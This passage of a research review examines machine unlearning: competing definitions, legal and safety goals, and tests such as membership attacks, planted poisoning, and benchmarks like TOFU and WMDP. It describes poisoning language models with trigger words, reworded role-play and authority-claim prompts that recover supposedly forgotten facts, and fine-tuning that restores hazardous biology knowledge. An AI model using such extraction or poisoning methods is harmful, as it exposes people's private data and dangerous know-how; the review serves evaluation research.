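A defender of the template can reply that the two verdicts concern different questions and so do not contradict each other. The new sum is the one a clinic without Dana would have published, and visitors to the old page saw a number they would not have seen without her. But a defender who replies this way can no longer say that a system has simply "unlearned" something.

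Another option is to require a system to satisfy every definition, but for some tasks no unlearning algorithm can. When someone withdraws their data from a dataset whose exact median has been published, exact unlearning requires publishing the new median. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues' definition can forbid this because the new median may expose someone who stayed.

A combined standard would also forbid ordinary services. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues surveyed earlier definitions and found that every definition that perfect retraining fails to satisfy also rules out the exact sum and the public notice board.

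### Capabilities without a reference model

Some capabilities have no obvious reference model. Triantafillou and colleagues leave them out of their definition, with edge detection as an example.

More computing power would not help build a reference model for unlearning edge detection, because nobody knows which photos to leave out of the training data. When the reference is known but too expensive to build, such as a frontier model retrained without one novelist's books, a developer can at least use a stated substitute.

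But the reference in the template does not have to be a model. For a dangerous ability, it could be the same user with only a textbook and a search engine. Suppose 5 of 100 biology students can complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task without the model, 30 can with the original model, and 6 can with the unlearned one. The unlearned model gives the students almost no extra help.

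A model that refuses every biology question might get the same result as one that never learned biology, so this reference cannot distinguish removal from suppression. The lack of a reference model therefore rules out definitions based on retraining, but not the template.

### What the template permits when its slots are open

The template can't be used to judge unlearning until someone specifies its parts, such as the reference model and what the observer can see. Some choices make the test useless. A developer can pass without changing the model if the reference is the original model or if the observer sees nothing.

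The natural fix is to require a reference that does not depend on the deleted data, as Koloskova and colleagues do. This rules out the original model as the reference, but also rules out two definitions in the table. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues give the deleted values to the simulator that produces their reference. Cohen, Smith and colleagues' reference includes messages that other people sent because of Dana's data, such as Bob's copy of Dana's post. The requirement also still allows an unlearner that always publishes 0.

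Differential privacy has a general definition even though someone must choose ε, but choosing a reference model for unlearning is a different kind of choice. Changing ε only makes the standard stricter or looser, so an algorithm that passes with ε = 0.1 also passes with ε = 1. Reference models can't be ordered from looser to stricter in this way. For example, a chatbot that can still describe a withdrawn novel's plot from reviews may match a model retrained without the novel, but not one trained without any text about the novel. A chatbot that knows nothing about the plot could match the second model but not the first.

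One proposal is to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella word and add qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning". These qualifiers describe only the target, so a reader still would not know the reference, the observer or the required closeness. Yoon and colleagues, who accept the proposal on certain conditions, say that a qualifier must also limit what counts as evidence. They object to papers that aim to delete data but report success because the model no longer gives the original answers, since the model could do this by refusing to answer.

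The general term "unlearning" can work if each paper fills in all four slots of the template. The template therefore provides a standard form for stating a claim, but no one can use it to judge whether a system has unlearned something until someone has chosen what to compare.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use "unlearning" to cover both removing the effect of training data from a model and suppressing content in its outputs. They argue that achieving either goal doesn't guarantee the other.

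Suppressed information may still affect a model's other outputs, and suppression can require the developer to keep the information. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognize Spiderman, so the whole system still contains the information the developer wanted to remove from the image generator.

Removal does not guarantee suppression because models generalize. A model retrained without a particular phone number may still produce it, since it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also describe a model retrained without one person's records but with those of similar people. If a user enters that person's address and other details, the model may infer something about their health.

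A developer could try to prevent this by removing more data, but it is hard to know where to stop. Removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman would still leave photos of people in Spiderman costumes, while removing everything about comics, spiders and the colors red and blue would take out far too much.

The template explains why a guarantee about weights does not solve this problem. The guarantee carries over to outputs, but it ensures only that they resemble the retrained model's. If the retrained model can draw Spiderman, the unlearned model may be able to as well.

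Privacy law, copyright and safety policy each need a different mix of removal and suppression. One way to fill in the template for each is:

| Purpose | Target | Reference | Observer | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy under EU law | Information about an identifiable person | A model that does not reveal it | Anyone using reasonably likely means | An insignificant chance of obtaining it |
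| US copyright | Protected expression | Outputs that do not infringe | A court comparing two works | A legal judgment, with no formula |
| Dangerous knowledge | Help with causing serious harm | The same user without the model | A user with particular skills and materials | A limit on the added risk |

### Erasure under European privacy law

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, with some exceptions. Withdrawing consent can be such a ground, so Dana could ask the clinic to delete the reading from its spreadsheet. Bogen and colleagues note that machine-learning papers often assume the right also covers trained models, though that is still open to debate.

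*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) partly answers this question. In it, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep GDPR enforcement consistent across countries, concluded that a model's weights may still contain personal data from training, so regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

According to the EDPB, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining a person's data from it, either directly or through queries, is insignificant. This must hold for everyone whose data the developer used in training. Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. A public model may therefore need to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can use. The EDPB adds that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks.

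This standard and retraining can give different results in both directions. Suppose a chatbot's developer retrains it without Dana's blog, and it can still reveal Dana's blood pressure because a friend posted about it. The chatbot fully meets the retraining standard but fails the test for anonymity. A differentially private model might pass that test before anyone deletes anything. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to a model's operation if that operation involves no personal data. Dana's request would then seem to cover the developer's stored data but not the model.

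Regulators can order a developer that used personal data unlawfully to erase that data. If that is not possible, they can order the developer to erase the whole training dataset, the model or both, where this is proportionate. In deciding whether it is proportionate, they may consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

The EDPB also suggests that developers let people report personal data that a model has memorized, and then look for unlearning techniques that could deal with it. Elsewhere it lists "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data". Both suggestions are among the extra safeguards that may help a developer justify using personal data without consent. The EDPB distinguishes such safeguards from what the law already requires, so the opinion does not establish that either removal or suppression satisfies Article 17.

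A court decision about search engines gives some support to suppression. According to Bogen and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that Google had to remove certain links from its search results in EU countries, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information.

A proposed change to the GDPR would put removal first and suppression second. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) confirms that EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that this position includes a rule for sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in AI training data by accident. A developer who finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

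The rule might apply to a chatbot that picked up Dana's reading from a web forum, but not to a clinic that collected it on purpose. The rule is not yet law, and Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. Regulators would therefore still have to decide when a model contains personal data.

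### Copyright

US copyright protects the way a work expresses something, but not the facts or ideas in it. Building a dataset or training a model can involve copying protected works, and the model's outputs can copy them again. Some of this copying may be fair use, depending on the facts of the case. Bogen and colleagues think courts are less likely to accept that defense for an output that is substantially similar to the original, unless it parodies or comments on the original.

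Removing a work from the training data does not prevent a model from producing outputs that resemble it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included personal photos in which the character appeared. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", the model produced a recognizable version. CommonCanvas is in effect a model trained without the forget set, and its outputs may still infringe copyright.

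Suppression faces a different problem because nobody has a formula for substantial similarity. Courts use subjective tests, and a feature such as a color scheme may matter for one work and not for another. A filter strict enough to catch every infringing image of Mickey Mouse would probably also block parodies and unrelated cartoon mice.

Retrained models might also serve as evidence in court. Suppose an artist accuses a developer of copying a picture. The developer could retrain the model without the picture, show that it still produces a similar image, and argue that the original model created the image independently. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because the training data may still contain other copies of the picture or works based on it. A different image from the retrained model would also be weak evidence for the artist, since two models trained on the same data can give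 different outputs.

Comparing distributions, as definitions of data deletion do, would help with the second problem. If 40 of 100 models trained with the picture produced a similar image, and only 1 of 100 trained without it did, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. But this comparison would take 200 training runs, and it would not reveal whether other copies of the picture remained in the data.

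### Dangerous knowledge

Safety policies mostly address what a model could help someone do. Bogen and colleagues quote a US executive order, since rescinded, about models that make it much easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also quote a version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. Under that version, a model was high risk if it would enable someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create such a threat.

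Removal makes the most sense for data that is dangerous on its own, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But the danger often comes from combining harmless facts. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course.

Whether unlearning makes a model safe also depends on what the user already knows. Someone who has found dangerous instructions elsewhere could paste them into a prompt and ask about a difficult step, and a model that had never seen the instructions might still be able to explain it. An unlearned model may therefore be unsafe even if it matches a model retrained without any of the dangerous documents.

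An output filter could block some of these answers, but only if the developer controls the system. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter or train it further. Bogen and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on unrelated, harmless data brought back hazardous biological knowledge that researchers had tried to remove.

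## Measuring the deletion of training examples

For most neural networks, nobody can prove how close an unlearned model is to a retrained one, so researchers estimate it from the models' outputs. The easiest measure to check is accuracy on the forget set, but low accuracy there does not show that deletion worked.

### Why low accuracy is the wrong goal

In the earlier zebra example, a retrained model could recognize none of the forget set or all of it, depending on what data remained. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di et al., 2024) adds that a retrained model's accuracy is hard to predict on examples the original model got wrong.

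A model retrained without the forget set can still be highly accurate on it. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, studied a network that predicts people's ages from photos and was 99% accurate on its training data. After retraining without the forget set, it still classified 85.6% of that set correctly. An unlearning method that reduced this accuracy to zero would be much further from the retrained model on this measure than one that did nothing.

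An unusually high error can also reveal that an example was deleted. Suppose models that never saw Dana's scan usually give the correct diagnosis a probability of about 70%. If the clinic's unlearned model gives it 0.01%, anyone who knows the usual range can guess that the scan was deleted. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) saw this pattern in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* when they deleted random strings from PaLM 2, a Google language model. With one method, the strings were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning. By the tenth pass, they were as easy to detect as before unlearning began.

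The right point to stop unlearning differs between examples. Each example has its own target error, the error a retrained model would make on it, and the developer does not know that target without retraining. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the problem of *missing targets*. The model's error should also rise on some retained examples if the forget set contained similar ones.

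An unlearning method may fail even when given the target probability for each example. Hayes and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn random strings, and stopped training on each string once its probability fell to the average assigned by models trained without it. The probabilities of many strings kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a low probability. A strong membership test was still over 75% accurate.

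### The gap to the retrained model

A better measure is the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. A large gap shows that the two models behave differently on average, but a small gap is only weak evidence that they behave alike. For example, with a forget set of 100 photos, the retrained model might get photos 1 to 85 right and the unlearned model photos 16 to 100. Both are 85% accurate, but they disagree on 30 photos.

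Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues found that several methods had similar gaps but scored very differently on a stricter test. Simple fine-tuning on the retain set did badly on both measures and left accuracy on the forget set at 93.6%.

### One threshold for all examples

The simplest membership test for unlearning compares the unlearned model's errors on deleted examples with its errors on examples it never saw. The tester uses half of these errors to choose a threshold that separates the two groups, then checks the threshold on the other half. This test needs only one unlearned model.

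A single threshold can fail because some examples are much easier than others. Suppose a model gives the right label for an easy photo a probability of 99% if it was trained on the photo and the photo was then deleted, and 97% if it was never trained on it. For a hard photo, the probabilities are 60% and 20%. With a threshold of 80%, the easy photo is above the threshold and the hard one below it in both cases, so the test can't distinguish a deleted photo from one that was never used. Separate thresholds of 98% for the easy photo and 40% for the hard one would identify both deletions.

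### A separate test for each example

Hayes and colleagues built such a test, called U-LiRA, by adapting a strong membership attack to unlearning. For each example, it works as follows:

1. Train many models with the example and delete it from each. Train many others without it.
2. Record the probability p that each model gives to the right answer, rescaled as log(p/(1 − p)) so that the values roughly follow a bell curve.
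3. Fit one bell curve to each group.
4. See which curve better explains the output of the model being tested.

For instance, the rescaled values might average 0 (p = 50%) for models trained without the example and 2 (p = 88%) for models from which it was deleted, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A model with a value of 1.5 is then about 2.7 times as likely to have come from the second group as from the first.

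Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, and deleted 40 sets of 200 images from each. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the single-threshold test were both over 78% accurate. After unlearning with the two strongest methods, the single-threshold test fell below 55%, close to guessing, while U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger than the single-threshold test's. The single-threshold test therefore made these methods look more private than they were, although both tests ranked the methods in a similar order.

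Every method also made some deleted images easier to detect than before. The results for language were worse. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 on random strings, invented private details and false answers, then tried to delete each group. For the private details and false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%.

U-LiRA can fail too. Its bell curves may fit poorly, for example if an unlearner produces values with two separate peaks. Its results also depend partly on chance. For one image that it usually detected, U-LiRA misjudged 10 of 100 models that had deleted the image, though the models differed only in the order of their training data. Finding nothing in one model is therefore weak evidence that the unlearning method works.

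### From error rates to ε

Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. Suppose a test correctly flags 20% of deleted examples and wrongly flags 1% of unseen ones. With equal numbers of each, about 95% of the examples it flags are deleted ones, yet its accuracy is only 59.5% (the average of 20% and 99%), close to the 50% expected from guessing.

These rates also put a lower limit on ε. If the false alarms come from retrained models, the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning requires

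0.20 ≤ e^ε · 0.01 + δ.

If a test catches 20% of deleted examples with 1% false alarms and δ is near zero, e^ε must be at least 20, so ε is at least about 3. A test that caught 59.5% with 40.5% false alarms would be equally accurate, but its results would imply only that ε is at least 0.38. Researchers therefore often report how many deleted examples a test catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

For any test with a false-alarm rate FPR and a miss rate FNR, the limit is the larger of

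ln[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR] and ln[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR].

The lower limit on ε depends on the choice of δ. With δ = 0.19, the 20% and 1% in the example would be consistent with ε = 0. The limit also depends on how accurately the rates are measured. If 5 of 512 retrained models trigger a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%, which would reduce the limit from 3 to about 2.2. A low estimate does not show that ε is small, because a better test might produce a higher one.

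The rates should come from repeating the same deletion many times. Pooling different examples from a single model gives a larger sample, but deriving a limit on ε from the pooled rates requires further assumptions.

### The NeurIPS competition

The first NeurIPS unlearning competition, held in late 2023, based its score on this calculation. Its 1,121 teams had to delete some people's photos from the age-guessing network in about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

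For each deleted photo, the organizers compared the outputs of 512 unlearned models with those of 512 retrained ones. They tried many decision rules with one or two thresholds and kept the one that gave the highest ε. Two thresholds help when the unlearned models' outputs cluster in the middle of the retrained models' range. A photo with an ε below 0.5 received the most points, and the points halved with each further 0.5 of ε, so a photo with an ε of 3 received 1/64 of the maximum.

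The score was the average over all photos, multiplied by the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's on the retain set, and again by the same ratio on new photos. A method 90% as accurate as the retrained model on both therefore lost 19% of its score.

Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues later tested seven of the top entries more thoroughly, and several beat the best earlier methods. The entry that was best at forgetting removed 99% of the network's weights and lost the most points for utility. The ranking stayed stable under all versions of the evaluation except the one that needed the least compute. That version, which the competition used, started every unlearning run from the same original model and underrated one entry.

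The entrants had tuned their methods to this score, but the earlier methods had not been tuned to it. On a second dataset, with little or no further tuning, only some of the top entries still did better. Each estimate also applies to only one dataset and one forget set, while the usual definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning covers all datasets and forget sets.

### Comparing outputs example by example

A model that answers at random can pass U-LiRA, because it treats deleted and unseen examples alike. Georgiev and colleagues avoid this by comparing unlearned models directly with retrained ones. For each example, they record the *margin*, which measures how strongly a model favors the right answer over the others. They calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the margins of 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models. The result, which they call KLoM, is 0 for a perfect match.

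Suppose the retrained models' margins on a photo average 2, with a standard deviation of 1. With the same standard deviation, unlearned models averaging 3 would score 0.5. Models averaging 0 because they had lost all knowledge of the photo would score 2, which is worse, so a method can no longer succeed by destroying the model.

Georgiev and colleagues apply the measure to forgotten, retained and new examples, and look at the worst 5% as well as the average. By this standard, earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. Their own method predicts what a retrained model would output, then fine-tunes the model to match. It came close to retraining with much less computation per deletion. That figure excludes the one-time computation needed to learn to make the predictions, which in the most accurate version involved training thousands of models.

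KLoM checks one output at a time, so a low score does not rule out a difference that appears only when someone combines several outputs. KLoM also gives no direct value for ε.

### Privacy and closeness to retraining

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions that these tests had tended to combine: whether someone can tell that an example was deleted, and whether the unlearned model matches a retrained one. The answers can differ because unlearning can change a model's outputs even on examples it never trained on. Suppose retrained models give the right label for a photo a probability of 70%, but unlearned models give it 50%, whether they deleted the photo or never saw it. Someone with only the unlearned model cannot tell whether the photo was deleted, even though the model does not match the retrained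 one.

The RULI method runs two tests for each example. The privacy test compares models that deleted the example with models that never trained on it but deleted other examples. This comparison resembles Sekhari and colleagues' definition, which also applies the unlearner on both sides. The efficacy test compares models that deleted the example with retrained models.

The privacy and efficacy tests can give very different results. For a method that pushes many weights to zero, the privacy test was only 54.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, so the method revealed little about which images it had deleted. But its outputs on those images were easy to tell from a retrained model's, which the efficacy test did with 81.1% accuracy.

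Naderloui and colleagues also tested deletion on images that the original model had strongly memorized, mixed with ordinary ones. Most training images are hard to detect as training data even before unlearning, so a random forget set can make a method look safe. With a version of gradient ascent, the share of deleted images detected at a 1% false-positive rate was 7% for random images and 22.75% for the memorized ones. The researchers suspect that averaging updates over a mixed batch has too little effect on the memorized images.

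Another method, SCRUB, had almost the same accuracy gap (7.5 percentage points, compared with 7.75), but the test identified only 8.53% of the memorized images. The accuracy gap therefore did not reflect most of the difference in leakage.

The choice of images mattered more than the new test, RULI. After unlearning with SCRUB, U-LiRA detected 1.13% of random images from one class and 8.6% of memorized images, while RULI detected 11.8% of the memorized images. Some of RULI's other figures come from small samples. One experiment had only 250 unseen images, so a 1% false-alarm rate meant two or three false alarms.

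### Tests with planted effects

Another approach uses planted effects, like the markers that data owners can add to check on a provider. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran the poisoning experiments that Yoon and colleagues cite, in which the forget set contained every poisoned example. Their simplest test adds random noise to a few training inputs:

1. Add the noise before training and keep a copy of it. It is too weak to affect the model's accuracy much.
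2. After unlearning, take each original input without the noise and calculate which small change to it would raise the model's error fastest.
3. Measure how well that change lines up with the saved noise.

If the noise no longer affects the model, the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With 500 altered inputs, their average should be within about 0.09 of zero 95% of the time, so an average of 0.2 would be strong evidence that the noise still affects the model. The test takes one training run instead of hundreds, but the tester needs access to the model's gradients and must add the noise before training.

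They also added poisoned training data that lowered overall accuracy, made an image classifier mislabel chosen photos, or made a language model misjudge the sentiment of text containing a trigger word such as "Disney". None of the eight unlearning methods they tested removed every kind of poison, even with a fairly large compute budget.

*MUBox* (2025) found that most of the methods it compared stopped an image classifier from responding to a planted trigger, such as a small patch, while keeping its accuracy high. Results varied more for other kinds of poisoning, so a method's success at removing one planted effect is weak evidence that it will remove another.

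If an effect disappears when the model is retrained without the deleted data but survives unlearning, that data still influences the unlearned model. Yoon and colleagues value such tests because a model cannot pass them just by avoiding particular outputs. But passing a test provides evidence only about the effect that was planted.

### Leaks about retained examples

Tests that cover only the forget set can miss harm to people whose data stays in the model. Hayes and colleagues found that one method made nearly 70% of the retained images they tested easier to identify as training data. They think this is partly because many methods train further on the retain set, which can increase memorization.

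Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, report a similar effect after full retraining. A standard attack labeled 80.27% of retained CIFAR-10 images as training data before the deletion and 90.87% afterward. On the larger TinyImageNet dataset, the share rose from 72.30% to 83.43%. These figures do not include false alarms. An attack that labeled every image as training data would score 100%, so the increase alone does not prove that the retained images became easier to distinguish from unseen ones.

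The main attack by Fu and colleagues sorts examples into deleted, retained and unseen, using a model's outputs from before and after the deletion. On TinyImageNet, it was 95.6% accurate overall against SISA, which retrains only the models whose data changed. SISA's deletion is exact, so the leak comes from letting someone compare the two versions of the model. Of the three defenses they tested, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

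### Slightly altered inputs

An unlearned model can also match a retrained one on the deleted examples but not on near copies of them. Hsu and colleagues call the leftover knowledge of these altered images *residual knowledge*. On CIFAR-10, it appeared after changes of only about 0.03 in size.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement on altered inputs is "inevitable" when inputs have many dimensions, even under (ε, δ)-unlearning. That word overstates the theorem, which assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. It also guarantees disagreement near a given input only with a probability of roughly 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), or about 0.003% when ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The experiments are therefore better evidence of a practical problem than the proof. Hsu and colleagues reduced residual knowledge by training the model further with a penalty for recognizing altered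 copies.

### Relearning a deleted class

If the forget set is an entire class, the unlearned model should no longer recognize that class. Some methods achieve this mainly by changing the network's last layer, which turns internal features into labels, and leave the features that distinguish the class in place. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) tests whether those features remain, using only the released model and the name of the class.

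One method generates random feature values and labels them using the model's last layer. It keeps the most confident labels and changes the least confident ones to the deleted class, since uncertain points tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. It then retrains only the last layer on these artificial points and tests it on real images.

Recovering the class this way does not prove that the model remembers the deleted images. A network that has never seen a zebra may have learned features of stripes and horses that could help separate zebras from other animals. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a retrained model that never saw the class, and only the excess suggests that information about the deleted images remains after unlearning. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, and some scored higher than the retrained model.

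### What the tests cost

The costs below are for the experiments described here, apart from the first row, which gives the minimum.

| Test | What a clear failure rules out | Models or access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | The same average accuracy as retraining | At least one retrained model |
| One threshold for all examples | Deleted and unseen examples looking alike | One unlearned model |
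| U-LiRA | A deleted example looking as if the model never saw it | 256 trained and 10,240 unlearned models |
| Competition estimate | Any ε below the estimate | 512 retrained and 512 unlearned models |
| KLoM | The same outputs as retraining on each example | 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models |
| RULI | Privacy or closeness to retraining, tested separately | 90 sets of training and unlearning runs |
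| Planted noise | Removal of the noise's influence | One training run, with access to gradients |
| Altered copies | The same behavior as retraining near deleted examples | A retrained model and many altered inputs |
| Class relearning | No more recovery than after retraining | The unlearned model's weights and a retrained model |

The competition's most thorough evaluation was repeated 20 times with fresh models, using about 20,000 original and 20,000 retrained models in total. In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues estimate that an earlier per-example test would need more than 2.5 million unlearning runs for each method. They suggest a weaker version that needs only one run.

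As Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues acknowledge, approximate unlearning loses its purpose if checking each deletion takes more computation than retraining. A developer could test a method once and then rely on it only if it works equally well on new forget sets and datasets and keeps working after many deletions. When Grimes and colleagues repeatedly deleted 1% of a classifier's training images, one method soon reduced the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

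## Measuring the removal of knowledge from generative models

A language model can state the same fact in thousands of ways, refuse to state it or make something up, and a tester can try only a sample of questions. Researchers therefore rely on shared benchmarks, which specify what a model should forget, which questions to ask and how to score the answers. Four of the best known, all from 2024, are TOFU, MUSE, RWKU and WMDP. Only TOFU and MUSE compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten.

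### Four benchmarks

TOFU, the "Task of Fictitious Unlearning" (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), uses facts that no model could have learned elsewhere. It contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A developer fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference for comparison is a model fine-tuned without those authors.

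TOFU's main score starts from the *truth ratio*, calculated for each question about a forgotten author:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer.

The ratio uses probabilities adjusted for answer length, and it is low for a model that knows the fact. *Forget quality* compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025), a survey, identifies the comparison as a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The score is the test's p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A score near 1 means the test found almost no difference. A separate utility score covers the other fictional authors, real authors and general knowledge.

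MUSE, by Shi, Lee and colleagues, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, texts that a developer might have to delete. It tests whether the unlearned model can continue passages word for word or answer questions about their content, and whether it reveals that the texts were in its training data. It also measures utility and whether the results hold up with larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests. In the Harry Potter task, the retain set includes pages from a fan wiki, so the retrained model can still answer some questions about the plot.

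RWKU, by Jin, Cao and colleagues, tests the removal of knowledge about 200 famous people. The unlearning method receives only the original model and the person's name, so there is no forget set to leave out of training and no retrained model to compare against. The benchmark has about 13,000 questions about the targets, many worded to get around unlearning. It also has questions about closely related people and facts, which the model should still be able to answer.

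WMDP, by Li, Pan and colleagues, contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge and leave out the most dangerous details. Each has four options, so the target after unlearning is 25% accuracy, which a model would get by guessing. General tests measure whether the model has kept its other abilities.

| Benchmark | What to remove | Compared with | What a good score can support |
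|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Fictional authors | Retrained model | Deletion of fine-tuning data, as far as the measured outputs show |
| MUSE | News articles and novels | Retrained model | Deletion of particular texts, on the same condition |
| RWKU | Knowledge of famous people | The original model's answers | Less recall of a person under the questions asked |
| WMDP | Stand-ins for dangerous knowledge | Guessing | Less ability to answer multiple-choice questions on the topic |

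### What a high score can miss

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues first tried on it worked well, but newer methods have nearly reached the top of its scale. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues applied six methods to the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Three scored at least 0.919 for forget quality on all three sizes of forget set: NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, which also rewards the model for plausible alternative answers.

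Two other methods change only the prompt, not the weights. Their forget quality fell from 0.266 and 0.405 with two forgotten authors to 0.001 and 0.006 with twenty. One of them had looked much steadier on its developers' measure, which fell only from 64.1% to 59.5%.

With two forgotten authors, forget quality is computed from only 40 questions. The score depends on the largest gap between the retrained and unlearned models in how many truth ratios fall below any given value. A gap of five questions, such as 20 against 25, gives a score of 0.919, and a gap of six gives 0.766. One question can therefore account for the difference between NPO, which scored 0.919, and RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set, which scored 0.765. Even a gap of 12 questions (30%) would pass the usual cutoff of 0.05, whereas with twenty authors and 400 questions, a gap of 10%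 would fail.

The truth ratio also doesn't measure whether a model still writes sensible answers. Suppose the retrained model gives wrong answers an average probability of 0.28 and the right one 0.40, for a ratio of 0.7. A damaged model that gives them 0.0028 and 0.0040 has the same ratio, although it will almost certainly write something other than these answers.

Unlearning often damages a model's ability to write coherent answers. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) measured how many words models' answers shared with the correct answers on the two larger TOFU tasks. Most earlier methods scored far below the retrained model because their answers were mostly nonsense. The retrained model still writes fluent sentences about authors missing from its training data, and those sentences share some words with the correct answers. A test that rewarded low overlap would have ranked the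 earlier methods as the best at forgetting.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho et al., October 2025) makes a broader criticism of scores based on a fixed set of reference answers, because a model can avoid those answers and still reveal the same knowledge in other words. The paper proposes generating text with both the unlearned and retrained models, then measuring the probability each model assigns to the other's text. On TOFU, many methods with nearly perfect conventional scores produced models that were, by this measure, further from the retrained model than the original model was.

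### Changing the questions

A *recovery test* checks whether removed information comes back. The result depends on the observer's access to the model, and the weakest observer can only ask it questions.

Gupta and colleagues tested this kind of access on the four methods that change weights, with two authors as the targets for forgetting. A second language model reworded each of the 40 questions in eight ways, for example by adding a role to play, claiming authority or turning the question into multiple choice. It revised attempts that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

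| Method | Forget quality | Leaks, all eight kinds | Leaks, direct questions | Leaks, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

With no unlearning, the model leaked in 87.5% of tests, and even the best method lowered that rate by less than 15 percentage points. RMU had the lowest forget quality of the four methods and the highest leak rate. With the other three, which had nearly perfect scores, the model still leaked in 72.8% to 75.3% of tests.

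Elaborate attacks explain only part of this, since direct questions, which stay close to the original wording, also produced leaks about 80% of the time. Forget quality doesn't measure the text a model generates, so a model can match the retrained model's truth ratios and still answer correctly when asked.

The leak rates may also include correct guesses. In the paper's main example, the model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone could guess from the name. The scoring model makes mistakes too. One reply described the same author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when the right answer was a florist and a game developer, but still scored 0.739. When one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, the automatic verdict was right for seven, with two false alarms and one missed leak.

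The obvious baseline is a model fine-tuned without data on the two authors, which could still appear to leak because of guesses and scoring errors. If it did so in 60% of the same tests, only 27.5 points of the original model's 87.5% leak rate would reflect what that model had learned about the authors, and NPO, at 72.8%, would have removed about half of that. If the baseline rate were 5%, NPO would have removed less than a fifth. Gupta and colleagues report the leak rate without unlearning but not this baseline, so they show that the answers remain easy to get but not how much of the training's effect is left.

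When the questions were translated into seven other languages, with no further rewording, only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks. However, this test used a different measure, which counted words shared with the right answer. The rates were 10% for German and zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Correct replies in another script may share few words with a reference answer. The original model's score on the translated questions would show how many leaks this test can detect.

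An observer can also supply some of the forgotten information and ask for the rest. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) gave models two true facts about a forgotten TOFU author before asking for a third. For the model unlearned with SimNPO, the overlap between its replies and the right answers rose to 0.544, slightly above the original model's 0.529. Facts about the same person are often correlated, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can still infer a forgotten fact from related ones. The same test on a retrained model would show how much of the overlap comes from clues in the two facts.

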